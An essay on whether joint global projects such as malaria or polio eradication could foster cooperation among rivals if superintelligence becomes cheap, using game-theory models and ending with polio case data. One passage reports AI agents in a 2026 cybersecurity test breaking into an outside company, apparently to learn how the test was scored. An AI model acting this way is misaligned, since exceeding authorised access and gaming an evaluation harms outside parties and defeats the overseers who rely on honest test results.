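# Positive-sum global projects as a route to cooperation when superintelligence is cheap

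## What is the idea, and what would have to be true for it to work?

Positive-sum global projects are large undertakings, such as ending a disease, that several countries fund and govern together and that can leave all of them better off. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) also recommend them as a way to keep the peace. These writers expect superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at most intellectual work, to be cheap enough for nearly any state or firm to afford. Countries could use it against each other, but they could also use it on a shared project, which these writers hope would succeed and leave the partners less hostile to each other.

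The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, back this forecast. *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI* (2026) quotes their slogans, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and "intelligence too cheap to meter". The goal is explicit, although today's prices and access rules don't match it.

In his January 2025 essay "Eight billion geniuses", published in his newsletter *Noetic engines*, the computer scientist Mark Daley considered the politics of an imagined world in which everyone has an assistant as able as a team of geniuses, an "IQ 500" system that costs next to nothing. A villager could then command as much research capacity as a Silicon Valley executive. Daley ends with five recommendations, including wider social safety nets and new norms for computing power. His second recommendation is to launch ambitious, positive-sum global projects, such as eradicating malaria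 and reversing desertification, run by coalitions of governments, companies and universities.

Daley makes that recommendation in two sentences, as part of a list that he admits is obvious, but the recommendation may be less obvious than he thinks.

### Three readings of the same future

Before making recommendations, Daley looks at cheap superintelligence through three schools of thought about world politics, which Goddard and Kertzer (2025) summarise in *How to Put IR Theory Into Practice*. Realists hold that because no authority stands above sovereign states, leaders cannot trust one another's intentions and must build up enough power to keep their states secure. Liberals hold that people everywhere want the same basic public goods, and that democracy, open economies and multilateral institutions deliver them best. They also think states gain more from trade than from conquest. Constructivists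 hold that ideas and norms shape world politics as much as armies and money do. For instance, war was once an ordinary instrument of policy, but over the past century it came to count as illegal except in self-defence.

In Daley's account, realists see near-free AI as a grave security threat because it gives any competent cell a superpower's ability to design weapons or mount cyberattacks. They expect governments to race for a head start or try to make AI scarce again by restricting access to hardware. Liberals point out that a tool that can design a bioweapon can also design a universal vaccine, and they expect bodies like the World Bank to grow into organisers of global projects. Constructivists think the story countries tell about AI matters most, and they expect countries to compete to look like its responsible guardian.

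The recommendation to launch global projects is mostly a liberal one, but that label covers two arguments that Slaughter separates in *International Relations, Principal Theories*. Liberalism, in her account, explains a state's behavior by its domestic politics. Institutionalism accepts nearly everything realists believe about self-interested states but still concludes that they can cooperate. Institutions make states deal with each other repeatedly, so a state that cheats now loses something later. They also collect information about who complies and make each new bargain easier to negotiate. Much of what Daley calls liberal is institutionalist in this sense. The distinction matters for rivals because the institutionalist argument does not require either country to be a democracy or to like the other.

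### When does sharing pay?

A situation is zero-sum if one party's gain is another's loss, as when two countries claim the same island. It is positive-sum if all parties can gain at once. A public good is a benefit that nobody can keep from others and that one person's use does not reduce. Free-riding means enjoying such a good without helping to pay for it. If malaria were eradicated worldwide, a country that had paid nothing would be as free of it as one that had paid billions. *Assuring Cooperation* (2010) lists infectious disease control and national defence as public goods, and notes that game theorists usually model such goods as a many-player prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not contributing, whatever the others do.

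So "positive-sum" describes the gains available from a project, whether or not anyone joins it. The table shows this with two countries that both own cheap superintelligence. Each can share, which means using its AI on a joint project, or race, which means using it to get ahead of the other. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | Country B shares | Country B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A shares** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
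| **Country A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both countries do best when both share. If B shares, A gets 4 by sharing and 3 by racing, so A should share. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by sharing, so A should race. Both sharing and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, and the payoffs don't guarantee that the countries will end up sharing.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma. In the usual story, as told in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, two hunters can catch a deer only together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who keeps waiting for the deer may find that the other has left to chase a hare. Jervis, in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, took the story from Rousseau and applied it to states. With no world government to enforce agreements, a policy that benefits everyone if others cooperate may bring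 disaster if they do not.

How much trust does A need? Call *p* the probability, in A's eyes, that B will share. Sharing is then worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Sharing wins only when *p* is above two-thirds. In general the threshold is

*p\** = *L* / (*L* + *M*)

where *L* is the price of misplaced trust (here 2 − 0 = 2) and *M* is what a country gives up by racing against a partner who shares (here 4 − 3 = 1).

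This little formula does a fair amount of work. Suppose cheap AI doubles the value of the joint project from 4 to 8 and changes nothing else. *M* rises to 5 and the threshold drops to two-sevenths, about 29%. Rivals who rather distrust each other could now cooperate. The AI researcher Eric Drexler's argument from abundance is in effect a bet on this change. But suppose that AI also raises the payoff of racing against a sharer, from 3 to 7. *M* is back at 1, the threshold is back at two-thirds, and all that extra wealth has done nothing for cooperation. **What counts is whether AI adds more to joint work than to a lone head start.**

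The problem is worse if racing against a sharer is worth 5 while the joint project is still worth 4. Racing is then better whatever B does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help in that case, because even a country certain that its rival would share would get 5 by racing and only 4 by sharing.

### Which game are the great powers playing?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the superpowers face a trust dilemma. They address an earlier decision, whether to build superintelligence at all, but part of their reasoning applies here too. They grant the realist premise that states care most about survival, but argue that a race threatens survival in three ways: a frightened rival may attack before the race is won, the winner may lose control of the system, and whoever controls it at home may overthrow the constitution. Each side should therefore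 prefer mutual restraint, provided it trusts the other to hold back too.

Their own example shows how much depends on that proviso. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks China has a 20% chance of building it if the United States holds back, and it regards the two outcomes as equally ruinous, so it builds. An agreement would reverse that decision if it brought the 20% below 10%, which would require much less than perfect verification.

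*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, gives a more mixed answer. It models two states that choose between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad an uncontrolled system would be, and how unsure everyone is that superintelligence is possible. Some values make both states pause, and others make both race. Some produce a "Trust" region that matches the table above, and others make the leader pause while the laggard races. The paper suggests that the room for a mutual pause currently looks small.

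Cheap AI could make a race either more or less likely. In the model, a mutual race is most likely when the two sides are nearly level, and AI that everyone can buy would tend to level them. But there is little reason to race for a lead that a rival can erase next month by buying similar AI, and in the same model a smaller prize for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain. Which effect is larger depends on how fast a short lead turns into a lasting advantage, which nobody knows.

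A two-by-two table is also a crude picture of diplomacy, because countries can watch each other, retaliate and renegotiate. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argued in 1983 that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of it, and that the real problem is how to enforce agreements without a higher authority. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, include some of these dynamics in a model of two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and as the leading firm's AI outruns it, the risk grows of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When risk is low, racing is a stable outcome and steady restraint between equals is not. When risk is high, the reverse holds. In between, both are stable, as in the stag hunt. Restraint is harder to sustain when the firms can't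 see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest, but do not claim to show, that the results might also apply to the United States and China.

### Two claims in one sentence

Daley writes that his grand missions would produce technological breakthroughs while "reinforcing norms of cooperation". These two claims need different evidence. The delivery claim is that AI makes previously infeasible projects succeed, and the relations claim is that working on them together makes the participants less likely to fight.

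The delivery claim and the relations claim can each hold without the other. Suppose two hostile neighbours pay for a joint malaria campaign along their border. AI designs a better vaccine and the disease is gone in ten years, but the two armies still face each other across the border. Relations could also improve even if the vaccine never works. If the two health ministries exchange case counts every week for ten years, officials on each side come to know whom to telephone, and when a patrol strays over the border, a call could settle the matter before anyone shoots.

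The delivery claim holds only if a shortage of expertise is what stops these projects now. Cheap superintelligence supplies ideas, designs and plans, but it does not in itself supply trucks, nurses or a landowner's permission to plant trees. If those are the bottleneck, making thinking a thousand times cheaper changes little. Someone also has to pay for the projects, and free-riding remains a problem even when the scientific work is cheap.

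The claim that joint projects improve relations between countries has more ways to fail. The goodwill has to reach the people who decide about war, who seldom work on the project themselves. The project also has to be what causes the goodwill. Countries that already get on are more likely to start projects together, so a finding that project partners rarely fight would prove little on its own.

It also matters how joint projects are supposed to create goodwill. An institutionalist would expect better information and repeated dealings, which raise *p* in the table without changing the payoffs. A constructivist would also expect each country to see the other differently. In Slaughter's standard example, the British and Chinese nuclear arsenals are comparably destructive, but the United States views them very differently. Joint work would be very valuable if it brought a country even partway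 from seeing its rival as the United States sees China to seeing it as the United States sees Britain. A realist would answer that the rival still has its warheads, and that a project that makes both countries richer may make the rival richer faster.

In the table, a country needs trust before it shares, but the relations claim is that trust comes from working together. Rivals who lack trust would therefore never start the project that was supposed to build it. One way around this is to start with projects where a country loses little if its trust is misplaced. In the formula, if a country whose partner defects still ends up with 1 instead of 0, the threshold falls from two-thirds to one-half. A malaria campaign may well qualify, since a country that carries on alone still saves lives. Katzke and Futerman note that the single international project to build superintelligence that some have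 proposed looks like the opposite case, where misplaced trust would do great harm. Trust that two countries build by fighting malaria together also may not extend to missiles.

### The assumption about control

Daley says his argument depends on what he calls the "superintelligent pocket calculator" hypothesis, that AI remains strictly a tool under human control. If AI claimed sovereignty of its own, he writes, the political calculation would be very different.

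An incident in July 2026 fell between those two cases. AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, an outside AI company. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and their main aim was apparently to find out how the test was scored. The agents did not claim sovereignty, but unlike a pocket calculator, they pursued their assigned task by means that nobody had authorised.

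Shared projects can lower *p* as well as raise it. Suppose one partner's agents, while working on joint health data, break into the other partner's ministry to find out how it measures progress. The ministry sees an attack and cannot easily tell whether it was an accident or a betrayal, so *p* falls even though neither government chose to race.

Yet the danger that AI will disobey also gives rivals a reason to hold back together. In the models of Roussel and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh, rivals benefit from restraint because racing may end in a disaster that harms both sides. A perfectly obedient tool removes much of that danger, and so much of the reason these models give for cooperating. In Daley's world, where AI is such a tool, cooperation therefore has to rest mostly on the appeal of the projects themselves. Where AI might disobey, fear can also motivate cooperation. Fudenberg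 and Koh report that in September 2026 the head of Anthropic called for slower development of the most capable AI, several rival executives voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for slowing it. But that is cooperation on slowing AI down. A government that does not trust its own AI agents has good reason to join such an effort, but that distrust makes it less likely to let those agents run a vaccine programme inside a rival's borders.

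## Does abundance give rivals a reason to cooperate?

Eric Drexler thinks that large enough gains from cooperating could give rivals sufficient reason to share. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2018 talk at an effective altruism conference, he asked what rivals would do if AI were about to give humanity a thousand times its present resources, and argued that fighting over them would make little sense. He developed the argument in a 2024 essay with the same title. "Paretotopian" combines "utopia" with "Pareto-preferred", which describes an outcome that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

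### Half of a much larger total

Drexler starts with a zero-sum case, in which two actors divide a fixed stock of resources. Say the total is 1 and each holds 0.5. If the total grows by half, both can gain, but an actor that takes 90% of the new total leaves the other with 0.15, down from 0.5. If the total grows a thousandfold, the same 90% split leaves the other with 100, which is 200 times what it had before.

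Drexler then assumes that extra wealth matters less the more one has. If utility is logarithmic, going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. If total wealth grows a thousandfold, a fair half is already an enormous improvement, and 90% adds fairly little to it. Trying to take 90% also invites resistance. "Greed brings risk", in his words, because the side that tries it could lose a fortune it could have had safely for the chance of a somewhat larger one.

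Drexler makes this case with diagrams, but we can put numbers on it. Suppose that the total grows by a factor *T*. A fair split gives each side half of it and a successful grab takes 90%. If the grab leads to conflict, the grabber ends up with 0.05, a tenth of what it holds today. Grabbing then pays only while the risk of conflict is below

*r\** = [*U*(0.9*T*) − *U*(0.5*T*)] / [*U*(0.9*T*) − *U*(0.05)]

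where *U* is the utility of a holding. With logarithmic utility this simplifies to ln 1.8 / ln(18*T*).

| The total grows by a factor of | Highest risk at which a grab pays, logarithmic utility | Highest risk at which a grab pays, linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 18% | 46% |
| 10 | 11% | 45% |
| 100 | 8% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 44% |

With logarithmic utility, a state that would have accepted a 15% risk of conflict in the world of modest growth would refuse it in the world of abundance. With linear utility, where every extra unit is worth as much as the last, abundance changes almost nothing. **The argument therefore needs states to have diminishing returns to wealth, and not only to become rich.**

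Abundance seems to give rivals a reason to cooperate when it comes to ordinary spending. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, calculated that if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of it would be enough to pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. A government in such a world could satisfy most of its citizens with a small share. But a military that measures its missile stockpile against a rival's has no obvious point at which to stop building.

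### How much the result depends on the set-up

With logarithmic utility, the gain from holding 90% of the total instead of 50% is always ln 1.8, or about 0.59, whether the total has grown by half or a thousandfold. Growth makes this gain smaller relative to what is at risk, because a party that tries to grab the larger share and ends up in a war loses much more when the total is much larger.

Drexler concedes in a footnote to the essay that logarithmic utility doesn't quite capture what he means. It treats doubling $100 million as equal to doubling $100,000, but most people would care far more about doubling their present income than about doubling a windfall that had already changed their lives. If he is right, the gap shrinks with abundance, and the argument is stronger than the table suggests.

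The same footnote adds a condition that is harder to meet, which is that decision-makers must face what is in effect a single choice about the whole expansion. At the 3.5% a year that Drexler gives as the usual pace of world growth, a thousandfold increase would take about 200 years, and no government plans that far ahead. Even very fast growth might arrive in steps. Ten doublings multiply the total by 1,024, but if the two sides bargain again at each doubling, and the grabber would lose nine-tenths of its current holdings in a conflict, the highest risk at which a grab is worthwhile stays at 16% each time instead of falling to 6%.

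The calculation also assumes that a conflict destroys the grabber's share of the new wealth. That may be wrong if superintelligence is cheap. A low price makes the wealth easier to share, but it also means that a country that loses a war could buy the same AI afterwards and grow rich anyway. Suppose a failed grab leaves the grabber with a tenth of its fair share of the *new* total. The break-even risk is then 20% at any level of growth, so abundance does not make a grab less attractive.

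The side that loses out from the grab can accept its 10% or fight for a fair half, but it gets only 0.05 if it fails. If the total has grown by only half, it should fight whenever its chance of winning is above 41%. If the total has grown a thousandfold, it should fight only above 83%, because 10% is already a lot. Abundance makes the victim more willing to give in, which makes grabbing safer.

The political scientist James Fearon analysed this trade-off for territory in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In his model, one state takes as much as it likes and the other either accepts the loss or goes to war. If the first state knows how much the other will give up before fighting, it takes exactly that much and there is no war. If it has to guess, taking more raises the risk of war, as Drexler says, but its best choice usually still carries some risk. A state with more to lose from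 fighting will give up more to avoid it. So abundance might bring peace without a fair division, and a country that has just given up most of its share would be an unlikely partner for a joint project.

### What if the rival gains more?

So far each side has cared only about its own holding. Realists object that states also watch the gap. Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), argued that liberals had misread realism on this point. A state has to worry about relative gains, meaning what it gains compared with its rival, because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. He wrote a state's utility as

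*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

where *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* measures how much the gap bothers it. Suppose a joint project would bring country A 100 and country B 140. A's utility is 100 − 40*k*, so A refuses if *k* is above 2.5. If AI makes the project a thousand times more productive, A gains 100,000 and B gains 140,000, and A still refuses if *k* is above 2.5. The size of the gains cancels out and only their ratio matters.

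Drexler's even split avoids this problem because neither side falls behind. But the same formula also makes grabbing more tempting. With *k* at 1, taking 900 out of 1,000 is worth 1,700 (900 plus a lead of 800), while sharing equally is worth 500.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, showed that Grieco's formula allows more cooperation than Grieco said. Grieco wrote that a state will decline to cooperate if its partner gains more. But if a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and *k* is 0.7, the state's utility is 0.5, so it should join. Lieshout also objected that Grieco ignored what happens if the state refuses. Suppose A would gain 100 and B 140 if they cooperated. If A refused, B would go ahead alone and gain 80 while A gained nothing. A's utility is then 100 − 40*k* if it joins and −80*k* if it refuses, so it should join however much it minds the gap. This situation may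 be common when AI is cheap, because a country that stays out of a project cannot stop its rival from getting rich.

Grieco's objection is also weaker when more countries are involved. According to *The absolute-relative-gains debate and the possibility of cooperation in varying situations*, a summary in CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, Duncan Snidal used Grieco's model and found that two states can cooperate more easily than realists expected if there are other states outside the agreement. Suppose a third country, C, stays out and gains nothing, and A compares itself with the average of its rivals. B gains 140, so the rivals' average is 70. A gains 100, which puts it 30 ahead, so its concern for relative gains is now a reason to join.

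The effect is weaker for a public good like malaria eradication, because C can free-ride. If C also gains 100, the rivals' average is 120 and A refuses once *k* is above 5, compared with 2.5 when B is the only rival. But C's presence helps only if A cares how it compares with C, and a great power with a single serious rival may not.

Open University's *China and the USA* notes that even many realists expect concern about relative gains, *k*, to be strong towards a powerful and hostile rival and weaker towards others. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced this concern to the constraints that states face instead of to their preferences. The most important constraint here is how much a state would lose by using force. If a rival would lose too much for war to be worth starting, its extra wealth is not a military threat. But if it would lose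 little, it can use that wealth for conquest, and states will watch every gap in gains. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, concludes that a state's concern for relative gains should be explained instead of assumed.

Powell's account fits Drexler's better than Grieco's does, because Drexler never claimed that wealth alone would be enough to make rivals cooperate. In the talk, he hoped for weapons that can only defend, which would let rivals escape the arms races that start when each side's defences look like a threat to the other. In the essay, he asserts that defence can be stable even between unequal rivals, but he leaves the argument for another occasion. This is a large omission, because if AI makes attack easier than defence, *k* rises, and a bigger total doesn't bring it down.

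### Goods that stay scarce

In the 1970s the economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" for things whose value depends on how one ranks against others. Growth can't give everyone the best house in the street or make two countries the world's leading military power.

Drexler replies partly that people may mind their rank less once everyone is rich. Billionaires could stay on top and build starships, he says, while the poorest would have only orbital spacecraft. But he admits that the desire for power over others "remains problematic". Bostrom and colleagues are more hopeful about ordinary people. They think most would rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. That is plausible, but people who have spent their careers competing to run a great power are probably not typical.

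Land is a harder case than status because states do fight over it. Drexler predicts that in a future of great abundance, fighting over resources in the South China Sea will look absurd. He may be right about the oil and the fish, but a thousandfold rise in output would not change how land is divided along the border between China and India. The 1993 agreement that *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* discusses confirmed a line that China had largely imposed after the fighting of 1962. India got less land than it wanted, and the goodwill that followed did not change the division.

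Rich states could in principle buy each other out of such disputes. According to Wikisum, a site of notes on political science, Fearon gave little weight to indivisible goods as a cause of war because states can usually make side payments. Abundance gives the buyer more to offer, but it also raises the amount the seller will accept. With logarithmic utility, a country that would once have given up its claim for a tenth of its wealth still wants a tenth after its wealth has grown a thousandfold, so the price rises as fast as the means to pay it.

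### Promises that a stronger state can break

Even if both sides prefer an even split and neither minds the other's gains, they may fight when they cannot trust the split to last. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. One side cannot credibly promise to keep a bargain once its power has grown, so the other may prefer to fight while it still has a chance.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this argument to superintelligence. It estimates a greater than 50% chance that a country that developed superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that no other country could restrain it. Such a country could promise beforehand to share its riches, and a rival would prefer that offer to a nuclear war, but nobody could make the country keep its word. Repeated dealings, which institutionalists rely on to deter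 cheating, don't help when one side can end them without fear of retaliation.

Abundance does little to stop a rival from attacking when it doubts a promise to share. Suppose A's AI is about to pull ahead, and A promises B an even split of the growth. B can trust A or attack now, while the odds are still even. War destroys a fifth of the total after growth. The winner takes the rest, and the loser keeps only 5% of today's total. B also ends up with that 5% if it waits and A breaks its promise. With logarithmic utility and a total that grows by half, B should attack if it thinks A is more than 41% likely to break its word. With thousandfold growth, that threshold rises only to 47%, because growth increases the payoff from winning a war as well as the payoff from sharing.

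Fast growth could make cooperation harder. Powell (2004) found that large, rapid changes in relative power can make bargaining fail even when a deal would spare everyone the losses of a fight. A slower shift leaves time to adjust the terms gradually. Powell (1996) linked the probability of war to the gap between states' shares of the benefits and their shares of power. An even split suits two equally strong states, but if one pulls far ahead within a year, it starts to think it could take the other half.

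A shared project can itself shift bargaining power between rivals. Powell (2006) showed that the same mechanism lies behind preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and conflicts over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis. Cheap energy and better computers also affect future bargaining power, because a partner can use its share of them to build weapons. A shared malaria vaccine would affect it much less, because it is much less useful to an army.

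If AI is cheap, rivals can erase a country's lead by buying similar AI, so the lead is hardly decisive. That is probably the best answer to the LessWrong post, which is about a country that reaches superintelligence alone. But prices usually fall after a technology appears, so there could still be a dangerous period in which one or two countries have superintelligence and the rest are waiting for it to become affordable. The promise to share would have to hold throughout that period.

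### Could AI make the bargaining easier?

Many deals that would benefit everyone never happen because they are too much trouble to arrange, a problem economists call transaction costs. The economist Ronald Coase is known for the idea that if these costs were low enough, the parties could reach an efficient outcome by bargaining among themselves. Nora Ammann, in *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, a 2026 essay written with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, argues that AI could make such bargaining possible between people, companies and countries. She credits Seb Krier of Google DeepMind with the same vision, which he calls "Coasean bargaining at scale".

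Ammann divides the work of making and keeping a deal into four parts: finding out the facts, working out what you want, agreeing on terms, and checking and enforcing the deal. AI systems representing each side could help with the first three by studying that side's interests and testing far more possible agreements than human diplomats have time for. This could greatly help a project with fifty governments, each with its own budget rules and demands about where to build the laboratories.

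But efficient bargains can be unequal, as Ammann acknowledges. In her example, Alice starts with 2 units, Bob starts with 1, and both double their holdings every year. Alice always has twice as much as Bob, but he reaches each of her levels a year after she does. That one-year lag is reassuring if they are neighbours, but if they are rival states, it means Alice's army is always a year ahead. By Grieco's formula, Bob should refuse such a deal if his *k* is above 1, and that threshold stays the same however many years the doubling continues.

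Faster talks also don't make negotiators honest. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's leaders gave this little weight because they expected Russia to bluster whether or not it meant to fight. In Fearon's model, a warning has no effect if giving it involves no risk or sacrifice, because a weak state would give the same one. An AI diplomat that works for one side has the same incentive to exaggerate, and the other side's AI would account for that.

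Evidence that is hard to fake would help more. Ammann proposes secure hardware, tamper-evident sensors and computations that outsiders can verify, so that each party can show it is keeping a deal without revealing its secrets. The LessWrong post suggests lie detection for leaders, and AI systems that refuse to help their own country subjugate others. It also warns that transparency can backfire, because a country may become more frightened when it learns how far ahead its rival is.

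Detecting a broken promise also doesn't punish it. Ammann's coalitions rely on being strong enough that attacking them would leave the attacker worse off, and she makes an exception for an attacker with a decisive strategic advantage. Better monitoring is therefore most useful where a betrayal would be harmful but not fatal. If a partner in a malaria campaign stops delivering bed nets, the others can find out within weeks and withhold their own contributions before they have lost much.

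## Which kinds of project give every country a reason to contribute?

Threatening to withhold money works well between two partners, but less well as the group grows. The economist Scott Barrett explained in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that countries that stop contributing to punish one free-rider also lose what their contributions were buying, and the more of them there are, the more they lose. When the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, other countries went ahead without it. A large project therefore needs to give each country some other reason to pay, and whether it can depends on how the contributions combine.

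### Five ways for contributions to combine

Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set two other rules beside that one. Call each country's contribution *x* and the amount of the good that everybody ends up with *X*:

- In a total-effort project, *X* is the sum of all the *x*.
- In a weakest-link project, *X* is the smallest *x*.
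- In a best-effort project, *X* is the largest *x*.

Suppose three countries contribute 5, 5 and 2. Everyone then gets 12 from a total-effort project, 2 from a weakest-link project and 5 from a best-effort project. If the first country cuts its contribution from 5 to 4, everyone gets 11 from the total-effort project. They still get 2 from the weakest-link project, because the third country's contribution is still the lowest, and 5 from the best-effort project, because the second country still contributes 5.

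In a weakest-link project, a country that does less than the others can't free-ride on their work, because its own effort sets the level for everyone. Hirshleifer concluded that free-riding therefore does less damage here than in the standard case. The main problem is countries that can't do their part or have more urgent problems, and the usual remedy is to send them money, staff and equipment. Barrett adds that a treaty may be the wrong tool, because treaties bind only the countries that choose to join and a weakest-link project needs every country. The constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO) comes closer to meeting that need, because regulations its assembly adopts bind every member that doesn't explicitly reject them.

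A best-effort project lets everyone except the strongest contributor do nothing. Hirshleifer expected undersupply to be worst for these projects. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports laboratory games that support this prediction, with players free-riding most under the best-effort rule and least under the weakest-link rule. Barrett is less worried because he cares whether the project gets done, not how many countries pay for it. If one country's own benefit exceeds the full cost, it will probably pay for everything. This was the case with the polio vaccines, which Americans developed for Americans and the whole world now uses. If no country would benefit that much, several have to agree on how to share the cost.

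Total-effort projects are usually harder. A country that cuts its pollution pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, and its factories may lose business to countries that cut less. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, dealt with this in three ways. It took effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with outsiders, so countries that stayed out lost trade. From 1990, rich members also covered the extra costs of poor ones. The enormous gains helped too. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the American cuts would repay their cost 65 times over even if no other country joined. Trade penalties don't remove the need for trust, though. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying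 Global Public Goods*, show that linking trade to a public good produces, at best, a coordination game like the stag hunt.

Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* adds two more types, in a table that Michael Wulfsohn reproduced for the research group AI Impacts in *Friendly AI as a global public good* (2016). One is mutual restraint, where countries supply the good by refraining from something, such as testing nuclear weapons. Countries have no expenses to share, but each has a reason to break the rule, so restraint depends on treaties and on norms strong enough to deter violations.

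The other is common standards. Hardly anyone wants to deviate once enough countries have adopted the same one, so it is worth turning other problems into standards where possible. Barrett describes how governments tried from the 1920s to limit the oil that tankers flushed into the sea, but failed because nobody could monitor the amounts. In the 1970s they required separate tanks for ballast water instead. A port can see whether a ship has those tanks and turn it away if it doesn't. By November 2003, countries with almost 97% of the world's tonnage had joined.

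### Ten countries and a bill for 50

If ten countries would each gain 8 from a project that costs 50, such as a reactor design that anyone could copy, the project is worth building because they would gain 80 in total. But no country will pay 50 alone to gain 8. Voluntary contributions don't work either, because a country that gives 5 loses it if the others give too little, and gives it needlessly if the others would have covered the cost anyway.

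A conditional pledge, a promise to pay that binds only if enough others also pay, deals with both problems. Each country promises to pay 5 if the other nine do too. If all ten sign, each gains 8 − 5 = 3. If any country refuses, nobody pays. A country that refuses gets nothing, so signing can never leave it worse off. In the earlier formula for trust, *L* / (*L* + *M*), the loss from misplaced trust, *L*, is now zero, so the threshold is zero too. A country can sign no matter how unlikely it thinks the others are to sign, provided that everyone pays into a common account before work starts.

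But the all-or-nothing condition has to be believable. Seven countries could cover the 50 at just over 7 each and still gain slightly. A country that refuses to sign may therefore bet that the other nine will drop the condition and build anyway.

If the cost is 45, that bet looks even better, because nine pledges of 5 are enough. A country that expects the other nine to sign gets 3 by joining and 8 by staying out. But if two countries stay out for this reason, the other eight raise only 40 and the plan fails. The organisers could ask all ten for 4.50 instead, but they would again have to convince everyone that a single refusal would end the project.

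If cheap AI cuts the cost to 7, one country can build the project alone and gain a net 1, while the other nine each gain 8 without contributing. The project no longer needs a treaty, a joint budget or a shared laboratory.

Even then, each country would prefer that another one paid. If ten identical countries decided at the same moment, using the same reasoning and without talking to each other, each would build with a probability of only about 1.5%, and the chance that nobody built would be 86%. At a cost of 0.70, that chance falls to 7%. Real governments talk to each other and differ in how much they stand to gain, so the one with the most to gain would probably build. But the calculation shows why Hirshleifer worried about best-effort projects.

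In this example, cooperation is both worthwhile and necessary only if the project costs between 8 and 80. If AI lowers the cost from 100 to 50, countries gain a reason to work together, but they lose it if the cost then falls to 7. Cheap AI can therefore make the projects more likely to succeed but less likely to improve relations, because nine of the countries can download a finished design without working with anyone.

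No country can complete a weakest-link project alone, because every country has to take part, however little each must spend.

### Polio, a weakest-link project near its end

In 1988 polio paralysed about 350,000 children in 125 countries, according to NDTV's *Why People Still Get Polio In Some Countries And Not In Others*. That year the WHO's assembly approved a campaign to eradicate the disease. National governments lead the campaign in partnership with the WHO, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Rotary International, UNICEF, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Gates Foundation, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI, 2024).

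The campaign expected to reach zero cases by about 2005. By 2003 it had brought paralytic cases down to about 1,900 a year. Two of the three types of wild virus are now gone, and the WHO's African region has been certified free of indigenous wild polio since 2020. The third type still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The table combines the WHO counts in ABC Color's *Los talibanes vacunan a 12,8 millones de niños contra la polio* (2026) with a later Pakistani figure from IANS's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case in 2026 from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026).

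| Wild polio cases | Afghanistan | Pakistan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 25 | 74 | 99 |
| 2025 | 21 | 31 | 52 |
| 2026 | 42 (to 25 October) | 11 (to 1 December) | 53 |

Pakistan has cut its cases by more than four-fifths since 2024, but the combined count has already passed last year's because Afghanistan's has doubled.

In autumn 2024 the Taliban stopped vaccinators from going house to house, so families must now bring their children to mosques or other central sites. In VOA's *Polio vaccination campaign begins in Afghanistan, as cases surge* (2026), a former UNICEF officer says that many families can't do this and that there are too few women vaccinators. The ban alone doesn't explain the timing of the surge, since Afghan cases fell slightly in 2025, the first full year after it. Perhaps the virus began to spread quickly only once enough unvaccinated children had accumulated. Xinhua's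 *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports that Afghan officials blame the mass return of refugees from Pakistan. Returning children miss vaccinations more often, but Pakistan's own cases were falling at the time, so the refugees are unlikely to be the whole explanation either.

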